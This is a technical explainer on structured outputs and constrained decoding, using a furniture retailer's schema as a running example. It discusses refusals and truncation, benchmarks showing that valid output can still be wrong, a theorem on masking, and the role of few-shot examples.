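A model can refuse a request for safety reasons, and a refusal does not have to fit the schema. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, presented this as a deliberate choice, and OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field that code can check. Anthropic marks the reply with a stop reason of "refusal" but returns status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code would miss the refusal. The retailer should send refused messages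 to a person, since a graphic description of an injury may be more likely to cause a refusal than a question about cushions.

The reply can also reach its maximum length before the object is complete. The mask has allowed every token so far, but the automaton has not reached an accepting state, so the text usually will not parse. Both companies also flag this case, and Anthropic suggests retrying with a higher limit.

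A model can keep following the rules without ever finishing. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, a model may generate whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt does not ask for JSON. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its parts, so a mask based on its syntax does not prevent this.

#### Where to put a reasoning field

Two details in Anthropic's guide affect the retailer's plan to put a reasoning field above the category. Anthropic's models output required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema, so an optional reasoning field will come after the category, too late to affect it. The guide also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The models can still reason at length beforehand, because the grammar applies only to the final output, not their built-in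 thinking.

### Checks that stay with the validator

The automaton reads only the model's output, not the customer's message or the retailer's database, so it can ensure that an order number has the right form but not that the order exists.

A schema can express some rules that involve several fields. Google's example for content moderation has two alternative objects, one with fields for spam and one with fields for acceptable content. The retailer could require an order number for every delivery message, although that would be a mistake if some customers don't give one. But a grammar has no practical way to check rules that compare or calculate values, such as whether a refund is smaller than the price or whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. Ordinary code can make either check in one line after the reply arrives.

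*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a writing tool that combines both kinds of check. GPT-5.6 reads a student's essay and generates questions about weak points in the argument, and it can attach a quotation from the essay to each one. OpenAI's Structured Outputs enforces the fields, but the schema allows null for each quotation, so the model does not have to produce one. The server then checks that each quotation occurs word for word in the essay and drops any that does not.

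The retailer can do the same with order numbers. Its code can remove spaces and hyphens from both the number and the message, check that the number occurs in the message, and then look it up in the database. A number that fails either check should go to a person.

Some of this checking can move into the schema if the program builds a new schema for each message. For a logged-in customer, the schema could list that customer's real order numbers, plus null, instead of a pattern. The model could still pick the wrong order, but it could not invent one. However, each new list needs a new grammar, which delays every request with providers that compile the schema first. XGrammar-2 reduces this delay for open models by reusing the parts that different grammars share. Anthropic also tells developers to keep protected health information out of schemas, because it stores schemas separately from messages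 and with less protection.

### When the schema has no place for the right answer

Suppose the retailer's schema had only three categories (billing, delivery and injury) and a customer asked whether the shop sells spare cushions. Without a mask, the model might reply that none of the categories fits, or make up a fourth. The validator would reject either reply, and someone could notice that a category is missing.

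With a mask, the model has to output billing, delivery or injury. Suppose that before masking, these had probabilities of 1.5%, 1.2% and 0.3%, and other replies had the remaining 97%. Rescaling raises the three to 50%, 40% and 10%. The output will be valid but wrong, and if it is billing, it will look the same as if the model had given billing 97% before masking.

Willard and Louf demonstrate format constraints by asking GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, for the year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it said that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only years from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. The pattern ensured that the answer was a year from the right century, but it left the model no way to say that it did not know.

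OpenAI likewise warns that current models will try to fill in the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may make up values. It suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values then, which works only if the schema accepts them.

A null option does not remove the problem either. Suppose a customer leaves out a digit and types "KL-20451". The mask allows the field's first token to be either null or a quotation mark. If the model opens a quotation mark and copies the number, the automaton reaches state 8, where only a digit may follow. The model cannot close the text or go back to null, so it has to invent a sixth digit. If the schema were only in the prompt, the model could copy the number as typed, and the output would fail validation. Enforcement replaces that visible failure with a correctly formatted order number that may belong to someone else. Checking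 that the number occurs in the customer's message would catch the error.

Every field therefore needs an option for inputs the designer did not foresee. Google's moderation example includes "other" among its types of spam, as the retailer's schema does among its categories. The retailer might also add "unclear", so that staff can tell messages the model could not classify from harmless questions about cushions. Adding the option does not ensure that the model will choose it whenever it should, or only when it should. The message from the customer whose daughter had a rash from a new mattress could still be labelled "other".

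The schema can lose information in a less obvious way when an input needs two values. The customer with the bruised arm also asked about a refund, but the category field holds only one name. Rule 2 gives the injury priority, so the refund request is recorded only if it appears in the summary. A list of categories would keep both.

Developers can look for gaps like these by running a sample of real messages through the model without enforcing the schema, then reading the replies that fail validation. Some will have trivial formatting errors, but others will show what the schema can't represent.

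### How often is valid output wrong?

The Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, has 5,000 records based on encyclopedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on meetings. Models received every source as text, so they did not lose points for misreading an image or mishearing a speaker. In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt, and a reply that broke the schema scored zero for all its values.

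All 21 models matched the schema on more than 84% of records overall, and none got more than 80.4% of values right. The best on values was GLM-4.7, an open model. The overall figures depend mostly on the encyclopedia passages, which carry about 93% of the weight, so the three sources are more informative separately:

| Source | Valid replies, lowest to highest model | Most values right | Most wholly correct objects |
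|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | 85.8% to 99.97% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | 74.6% to 99.5% | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 53.9% to 99.1% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | at most 0.9% |

A high rate of valid replies is weak evidence that the values are correct. On meetings, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B matched the schema on 99.1% of records but got only 15.2% of values right.

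The meeting scores probably exaggerate how bad the replies were. They come from only 115 records, and the strict marking described earlier lowers them sharply because meetings produce long lists and free text. On the more lenient measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4%. But even on encyclopedia passages, where the facts are short and clearly stated, the best model got one value in six wrong. Perhaps 3% of the checked answers for those passages also contain errors, too few to explain that error rate.

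The ranking of models is less certain than the gap. A different model led on each source, and Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, slightly outscored GPT-5 on encyclopedia passages. Singh and colleagues sell one of the models they rank, Interfaze-Beta, which is designed for structured extraction. It placed only sixth overall, but they still have a commercial interest in showing that general models get values wrong. All the models are now at least one generation old.

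#### What enforcement changed

Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test with three models, this time having the provider enforce the schema. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the schema in the prompt alone, followed by the figure for enforcement.

| Model | Valid replies | Values right | Values right among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
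| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

The last column divides the share of correct values by the share of valid replies. It is the most useful column because invalid replies score zero, which lowers the middle column. Among valid replies, the share of correct values changed by less than one point for every model. The two Gemini models got more values right overall almost entirely because more of their replies were valid.

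None of the three reached 100% valid replies, and GPT-5.4 did worse with enforcement than without, by about seven replies across 115 records. A working mask prevents objects that break the schema, so one of the documented exceptions was presumably responsible. The test's 2,048-token limit may have cut some replies off, and the providers may have rejected some schemas.

### Schemas that providers reject

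Schemas for company documents often need far more fields than the furniture retailer's three. *ExtractBench*, which Contextual AI published in February 2026, uses 35 PDFs of five kinds, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. People spent about 68 hours preparing the correct answers. The test covered GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

With the schema in the prompt, the models returned valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. None of the six models produced a valid object for any of the seven company filings, whose schema has 369 fields. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies and 31 had an extra comma before a closing bracket. Another 20 occurred because Claude models rejected documents of more than 100 pages, a limit unrelated to the schema.

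A mask should prevent the extra commas. But when the researchers switched to the providers' structured-output modes, the number of valid replies fell to 77. This table compares how many field values passed, added up over the six models:

| Kind of document | Fields in schema | Schema in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 45 of 360 | 44 of 360 |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 439 of 780 | 423 of 780 |
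| Research papers | 16 | 120 of 576 | 141 of 576 |
| Resumes | 31 | 240 of 1,302 | 0 of 1,302 |
| Company filings | 369 | 0 of 15,498 | 0 of 15,498 |

The enforced figures are sums of the scores for each model. The paper prints lower totals for research papers and sports results, but those totals do not match its own scores for the individual models.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the resumes. All three providers rejected the resume schema, which accounts for 26 of the 30 valid replies lost. On the other four kinds of document, 604 values passed with the schema in the prompt and 608 with enforcement. These totals are close despite large changes in both directions. On research papers, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 together went from 6 passing values to 80 with enforcement, having mostly returned nothing without it. The two Claude models went from 63 to none.

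*ExtractBench* suggests that enforcement also made some answers less accurate, since GPT-5 fell from 113 to 91 correct values on credit agreements. But an invalid reply loses all 13 of its fields, so two invalid replies out of ten could explain a drop of about that size. To find out whether a mask lowers accuracy, we would need a test where every reply is valid.

The resume schema has 31 fields, far below OpenAI's current limit of 5,000, so the providers probably rejected it because it used features outside the supported subset. Developers can often rewrite such a schema, but the researchers tested it unmodified. The result therefore shows that a schema written for a validator may not work as a constraint, and that developers need to test their schema with each provider before relying on enforcement. For schemas that are too large, Anthropic recommends flattening nested parts, making optional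 fields required and splitting the work into several requests.

### Which errors does enforcement fix?

Chavan's study, from September 2026, separates errors of format from errors of content. It gave five open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 14 tasks such as reading a receipt, filling in a schema or choosing which functions to call. Each model did every task without constraints, with Outlines and with XGrammar, always at temperature zero. These are the results without constraints and with XGrammar:

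| Model | Parameters | Valid output | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 92.9% → 100% | 87.1% → 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.6% → 100% | 77.7% → 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 92.9% → 100% | 92.9% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Both engines made every reply valid, and the content scores rose as well because some format errors hide a correct answer. Two of the models had read the prices on a receipt correctly but returned them as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. The mask blocked the quotation mark, so the models returned the same prices as numbers. This is how the 1-billion-parameter model with XGrammar outscored the unconstrained 3-billion-parameter model.

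Other errors remained. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask, because the schema required at least one call and the search satisfied that. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

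The evidence is weak for Chavan's conclusion that the remaining gap depends on model size. The study has only 14 tasks, so failing one can lower a score by up to seven points, and Qwen3-0.6B's entire 5.7-point gap under XGrammar came from the task with the missing email. The study is better evidence of which kinds of error still occur under a mask than of how common they are, and the empty email suggests that its scores are too high.

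A stricter schema could have required two calls if the provider supports a minimum of two items. OpenAI and Google do, but Anthropic enforces only a minimum of zero or one. The model could still have met the requirement by searching the web twice. Separate required fields for the search and the email would prevent that, but the model would still have to write the email.

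## Does forcing a format make the answers worse?

Forcing a format can make answers worse, but the token mask that enforces it is rarely the main cause. In tests from 2024 to 2026, most of the loss came from asking a model to reason inside a format, or from a format that left no room for reasoning. When researchers kept the prompt the same and added only the mask, accuracy usually rose or stayed about level. But some small models did much worse with the mask, and a mask can put a less likely answer ahead of a more likely one.

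### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They compared free-text answers with three ways of getting formatted ones: asking for JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt, using the provider's JSON mode, and converting a free-text answer with a second request.

On three reasoning tasks, accuracy was generally lower with stricter formats, while the two-step method did almost as well as free text. The tasks were school mathematics, tracking objects as people swap them, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better at picking one of 49 diagnoses in JSON mode.

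Some of the loss had a simple cause. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. The prompt mattered too. In one comparison on the mathematics problems, Tam and colleagues asked for JSON with and without a schema in the prompt, and used no mask:

| Model | JSON, no schema in prompt | JSON, schema in prompt |
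|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.7% | 48.9% |

About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on these problems did not parse, which probably explains most of its drop.

In November 2024, dottxt, a company that sells constrained decoding, published a reply called *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt argued that the prompts were not equivalent. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B had scored about 70% with free text and less than 10% with JSON mode. But the JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with the fields and a worked example, and ran it with and without a mask. Accuracy rose from 73% without the mask to 77% with it, and on the other two tasks from 77% to 78% and from 41% to 44%.

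Kurt also showed that the measured accuracy of free-text replies depends greatly on how they are scored. For one set of stored replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a looser pattern.

The reply has its own weaknesses. It tested one model, and the gain on Last Letter amounts to six of 150 questions. The enforced schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the masked model information about the answer. Tam and colleagues had found smaller losses with a newer model and a properly enforced schema. With OpenAI's Structured Outputs, GPT-4o mini scored lower than in free text on mathematics (91.7% against 94.6%) but higher on Last Letter (86.1% against 83.1%). These gaps are no larger than the variation between prompt wordings. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), an independent test prompted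 by the dispute, reported that structured outputs lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on some tasks, but found less clear results for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Why a mask cannot lower the chance of a right answer that it allows

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions a mask never makes the right answer less likely. Let Y be the right answer, written as T tokens. Then

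```
P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)
```

where Z_t is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t, after the earlier tokens of Y. The formula follows from the rescaling after each mask, which divides the probability of each token of Y by Z_t. No Z_t is greater than 1, and dividing by numbers of 1 or less cannot make the result smaller.

Suppose that, for one message, the furniture retailer's model would return the right object 70% of the time, a wrong category 10%, and a reply that opens with a code fence 20%. The mask blocks the fence, so Z_1 is 0.8. If every later Z is 1, the probability of the right object rises to 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, and that of a wrong category rises to 12.5%.

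At temperature zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token at each step. If it gives the right answer without a mask, and the mask allows every token of that answer, those tokens still have the highest scores, so the output does not change.

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- **The prompt is the same.** It does not cover a comparison between a free-text prompt and a JSON prompt.
- **The reasoning is the same.** The formula covers only the tokens of the answer. If the model reasons inside the JSON object, the mask can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect of that as indeterminate.
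- **The mask allows every reply that would count as right.** Suppose a scorer strips code fences and accepts what is inside. A mask that forbids fences then blocks replies that would have scored, and accuracy can fall.
- **The comparison is with a single attempt.** An invalid reply counts as wrong, with no retry.

### How a less likely answer can take the lead

The theorem covers how masking changes the right answer's probability, but not how that probability compares with those of other answers. Suppose a schema allows only two outputs, AB and BA. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first token and B 0.4. After A it gives B a probability of 0.1, and after B it gives A 0.9. Masking forces the second token, so the probability of BA rises from 0.36 to 0.4, while that of AB rises from 0.06 to 0.6, making AB the more likely output.

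| | AB | BA | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no mask | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | 58% |
| Valid replies only | 14% | 86% | |
| With a mask | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The mask allows both A and B at the first step because each can lead to a valid output, regardless of how rarely the model would follow A with B. Once the program has picked A, only B may follow, so the mask raises B's probability from 10% to 100%. Both answers become more likely, as the theorem requires, but AB is now the more likely of the two. At temperature zero, the masked model would output AB every time.

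If BA is the right answer, the mask raises accuracy from 36% for a single attempt to 40%. Validating and retrying would do better, returning BA 57% of the time with one plain retry and 76% with three. With three retries, the program would also return AB 13% of the time and raise an error 11% of the time. The masked program never raises an error, but it returns the wrong answer 60% of the time.

The example also shows how much a mask can distort the answers. Without it, 58% of the probability belonged to invalid outputs. The mask moved 54 points of that to AB and 4 to BA. A mask never lowers the probability of a valid output, so the most it can add to all the valid outputs combined is the invalid share. If the retailer's model returns valid output for a given message 98% of the time without a mask, the mask cannot change the probability of any category by more than two points. But this limit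 applies to each message separately. A model could return valid output 98% of the time across all messages and still almost never do so for an unusual one, such as a complaint that fits none of the categories.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) first described the distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With a grammar that allowed only `00000` and the five-digit strings that begin with 1, the share fell to about 30%. Many strings began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only more zeros. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for a model with no preference between the digits. Each of the 17 allowed strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives `00000` a probability of 1/2.

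This result is consistent with the theorem. The 90% includes strings of every length, and the grammar forbids most of them, so the mask blocked many replies that satisfied the request. Any string the grammar allows, such as `10101`, still became at least as likely as before.

#### Can the distortion be corrected?

The exact correction multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, without a mask, would go on to produce a valid output. In the example, A gets 0.6 × 0.1 and B gets 0.4 × 0.9, which restores the ratio of 14 to 86. Nobody can compute the chance of reaching a valid output exactly for a large model and an ordinary grammar, because it depends on every possible continuation. Discarding invalid outputs and sampling again also gives the exact proportions, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this is inefficient.

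Park and colleagues sample the same prompt repeatedly to estimate the chance that a given beginning leads to a valid output, and they lower the weight of beginnings that failed. They tested this with Mistral 7B on small programming problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. Their method gave correct programs 38% more often than plain masking on one group of problems and 73% less often on another. On one problem it produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for masking, and on another it produced 69, compared with 363. The method restores the model's own preferences, so it helps only if the model prefers the right answer.

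Özgü and colleagues use an estimate that takes less computation. They draw 1,000 outputs without a mask, record which ones end up valid, and train a small separate model to predict validity from the parser's position in the grammar. By a standard measure of distance, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the target than the one from plain masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. They measured closeness to the model's distribution, so the test does not show how many more answers were right. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to work under the grammar and reports an average gain of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

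### What happened when only the mask changed

Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of them solved the tasks, and the largest one only converted other models' reasoning into a final answer. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and added constraints one at a time. These are some of the results on Last Letter:

| Model | Where it reasoned | No mask | Mask on format | Mask also requires four letters |
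|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Inside the JSON | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Before the JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Inside the JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before the JSON | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Inside the JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

Enforcing the output format with a mask did not lower any model's average on the mathematics or letter tasks. For Llama 3 8B, where it reasoned mattered far more than whether a mask was used.

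The largest gains from a format mask depend on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON in a code fence as a failure, even if the answer inside is right. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on the mathematics problems without a mask and 86.7% with one, while the share of its replies that parsed rose from 0.2% to 100%. The gain would probably be much smaller with a program that strips fences.

Requiring four letters helped more consistently, since it gives the decoder information about the answer. Some of these gains were only formatting fixes that ordinary code could make, such as turning "H E N E" into "HENE", but others corrected wrong answers. In one case the model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the mask, it had to add a fourth letter and answered "oyaa".

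The retailer's list of categories is a constraint of this kind, and a small test on film reviews is closer to its task. Nguyen and colleagues had four Qwen models label each review positive or negative. A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. When they kept the prompt but allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The retailer should therefore use the same category names in the prompt and the schema.

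*The Format Tax* also ran the same prompts with and without a mask, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On mathematics, science and logic questions, six open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Asking for the format lowered the average by about four points, and adding the mask lowered it by less than two more. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 the effect was already there without the mask.

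The mask probably lowered scores slightly here because of how the replies were scored. When a reply did not parse, the researchers searched its text for the answer, so fixing the format added little or nothing to the score. The models also reasoned inside the format, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

Putting the schema and worked examples in the prompt did not remove the loss in accuracy. One likely reason for the loss is that a format makes models write less. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same question. Models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one where the length changed most.

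Newer commercial models lost little or nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average with a format than without one, and so did GPT-5.4 nano when no mask was applied. But with an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano fell from 88.9% to 29.5% on mathematics. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its results with a JSON mask were close to normal, so the drop probably happened because its training on enforced formats covered mainly JSON.

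### Tests in which enforcement hurt

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The main test gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B 1,000 problems each in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. It compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had a field for the answer but none for reasoning.

| | JSON requested in prompt | Schema enforced |
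|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Forcing the format cut the number of right answers by almost half. But a program that accepts only valid objects would have lost only one point, because many of the right answers given without forcing were in replies it could not use. The main harm was that invalid replies became valid but wrong, and a validator cannot catch those. The two Qwen models lost 12 and 20 points of answer accuracy, while SmolLM2 improved.

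On arithmetic, 32.2% of replies to the prompt had the right answer, but only 3.3% had it in a usable object. With the schema enforced, 5.3% did. A schema with a single answer field prevents the model from working through the steps first, so enforcing it changes the reasoning as well as the format.

The result of a second test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries, each with a date, time, duration, guest and topic. All the replies were valid with and without an enforced schema, but 91.5% of the entries were right when only the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.0% were right when the schema was enforced. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries under the schema, the only error was the duration. For example, the model entered one 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

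If the theorem's conditions held, a mask alone could not do this. When the replies are already valid, the mask has almost no probability to move away from invalid ones, so something else must have differed. The mask may have blocked a form that the scorer accepted, such as the same fields in another order, since engines often fix the order. The prompts may also have differed. The template that Ray prints does not list the field names, yet every reply without a mask had all of them, which suggests that the model received more instructions than the template shows. The wrong meetings are a real problem for anyone who runs the same software, whatever the cause, but the result is weak evidence that blocking tokens causes them.

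#### A 405-billion-parameter model that fell to 35%

Large models can also do worse when a format is enforced. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, compared plain JSON, enforced JSON and TOON, a notation designed to use fewer tokens, on 21 open models. Each model had to write four records: a list of users, an order, a company with departments, and an invoice. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% right on the first attempt with plain JSON and 35.0% with enforcement. Enforcement raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 0% to 75%.

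With only four records, each one is worth 25 percentage points. Matveev ran each record ten times, but at temperature zero the runs mostly repeat each other. Across all 21 models, the first attempt was right about 71% of the time with plain JSON and 70% with enforcement, so Hermes was an outlier.

Matveev suggests that the grammar pushed Hermes onto unlikely token sequences. By the theorem, this could not lower its accuracy if plain JSON and enforced JSON had the same prompt and the mask allowed every reply that the scorer accepted. One possibility is that Hermes usually put its JSON in a code fence, which the scorer accepted but the mask blocked. The provider's setting, `json_object`, shares its name with OpenAI's older JSON mode, which ensures only that the output parses. If it works the same way, the mask did not enforce the field names that the scorer checked.

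After up to three repair attempts, Hermes reached 100% with enforcement and stayed at 92.5% without it. But the benchmark started a repair whenever the output differed from the right answer. The retailer doesn't have the right answer for a new message, so it could not repair errors this way.

The prompt for TOON, an unfamiliar format, gave the rules of the notation and one general example. On the first attempt, the models got 90.5% of the user lists right but none of the companies or invoices.

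### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A model can avoid most of the loss by reasoning in free text and producing the formatted answer afterwards. There are three common ways to arrange this:

- **Two requests.** The first asks for an answer in free text, and the second converts it. In *The Format Tax*, this significantly raised accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2.
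- **Built-in reasoning.** The model reasons before its visible reply, and the mask applies only to the reply. This raised accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11.
- **A switch within one reply.** Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed this in January, in *Thinking Before Constraining*. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the program then turns on the mask. In the October experiments the trigger was the token that ends the text, so the program made the model add a JSON answer at the point where it would have stopped.

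Using two requests nearly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B. The switch added fewer than 15 tokens in the October tests. On the mathematics problems, the switch with a mask was the most accurate method for eight of the nine models and tied for most accurate on the ninth.

The formula explains why this order helps. The model finishes reasoning before the mask starts, so the mask cannot change the reasoning. Good reasoning also puts most of the probability on one answer, which leaves less for the mask to move. Suppose the model in the AB and BA example first works out that the answer is BA and then gives B a probability of 0.97 as the first token. With a mask, it will output BA 97% of the time instead of 40%.

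Free reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. Nguyen and colleagues also forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points. In writing tasks, *The Format Tax* found that built-in reasoning did not make up for the loss from LaTeX, but using two requests recovered part of it.

The retailer's task is mostly classification, where masks have done little harm, so it has good reason to enforce the schema. A reasoning step matters most when the category depends on an inference, such as whether a rash from a new mattress counts as an injury. The retailer can test whether enforcement does harm by running the same prompt on the same injury reports with and without the mask, stripping any code fences before scoring, and comparing the categories. If the categories differ on many reports whose output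 was already valid without the mask, the cause is probably a difference in the prompt, the field order or the provider's software.

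## What do examples in a prompt teach, and how many help?

Examples mostly show a model which task to do, which labels it may use and what an answer should look like. They can also teach it a new mapping from inputs to labels, though less reliably. In tests from 2025 and 2026, four examples raised GPT-5.2's scores by one to three points and a small model's by ten or more on some tasks. For several models, scores began to fall once the prompt held more than about 20 examples.

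### What one example conveys

In the furniture retailer's prompt, one example pairs the message about the collapsed chair with an object whose category is "injury" and whose summary is "Chair collapsed; customer cut a hand." The example shows that the reply begins with a brace, has no greeting or code fence, and lists the fields in a fixed order. It also shows one of the allowed labels and its spelling. The summary demonstrates a style, a clipped note of 37 characters that turns the writer's "I" into "customer". A model tends to copy such patterns even if no rule asks for them. An example mostly leaves unchanged any behavior it doesn't show, as Verma's few-shot prompt did with overlong text.

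The pair also shows a mapping, in which a message about both a broken chair and a cut goes under "injury". But one pair fits many rules, such as "someone got hurt" and "furniture collapsed", and only more examples or a written rule can distinguish them.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, looked for the parts of an example that a model needs by deleting the rest. The task was to turn students' requests for Python functions into numbered conditions and a logical formula, and the worked example had 1,749 characters. The procedure went like this:

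1. Split the example into pieces, and try the prompt with only one piece or with one piece missing.
2. Run the shortened prompt on two test inputs. Keep the cut only if both outputs match the original ones, and match again on a second run.
3. When no piece can go, split the text more finely and repeat.

Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the procedure removed an average of 65% of the characters, ranging from 38% in one run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87% in one run of Llama-3.3-70B. It deleted 73% of the notes on how one request related to the previous one, but only 43% of identifiers such as "P1" and 46% of the condition text. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that a model needs an example's structure but not its content. Their results only partly support this, because the condition text is content and was kept about as often as the identifiers.

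The shortened examples were also fragile. In ten reruns at temperature zero, two of the six models did not always reproduce the original result. When the researchers gave each model's shortened example to the other five, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output and 8 matched the full prompt's result exactly. The procedure checked each cut on only two inputs, so a shortened example could still fail on a third. The retailer could save some tokens by trimming its examples, but it would need to test the trimmed prompt on its own model and on a much wider range of messages.

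### Recognising a task and learning a new one

When an example labels "I paid twice" as "billing", the model only has to recognise the task, because its training already covered what billing means. If the retailer used an internal code such as "Q7" instead, the model would have to learn the mapping from the prompt.

Early evidence suggested that examples mainly help a model recognise the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Most of the benefit seemed to come from showing the models the set of labels, the format and the kind of input to expect. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that large models could follow examples that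 contradicted the ordinary meaning of the labels, while small models kept to the ordinary meaning. A mislabelled example in the retailer's prompt is therefore probably a greater risk with a large model than with a small one.

A model seems to need fewer examples when the labels better match what it already knows. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, had seven models sort software requirements (statements of what a program must do) into types defined by an international standard. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the model finds). GPT-4o scored 76% with labels from an older edition of the standard and 90.5% after the researchers relabelled the data to fit the 2023 edition. Every model also needed fewer examples to reach its best score with the new labels. The comparison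 is loose, because relabelling cut the number of types from 12 to 9 and the two scores come from different splits of the data.

#### Can a model use a mapping it has only just learned?

The test needs a mapping that no model could have seen in training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed 16 or 25 ordinary words at random on a grid or along a line. The prompt listed the words along a long walk, in which each step went to a neighbouring word, but did not describe the layout. Inside the models, the numbers representing neighbouring words grew more alike, so the layout could be recovered from them. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and the model had to name the partner of a new word.

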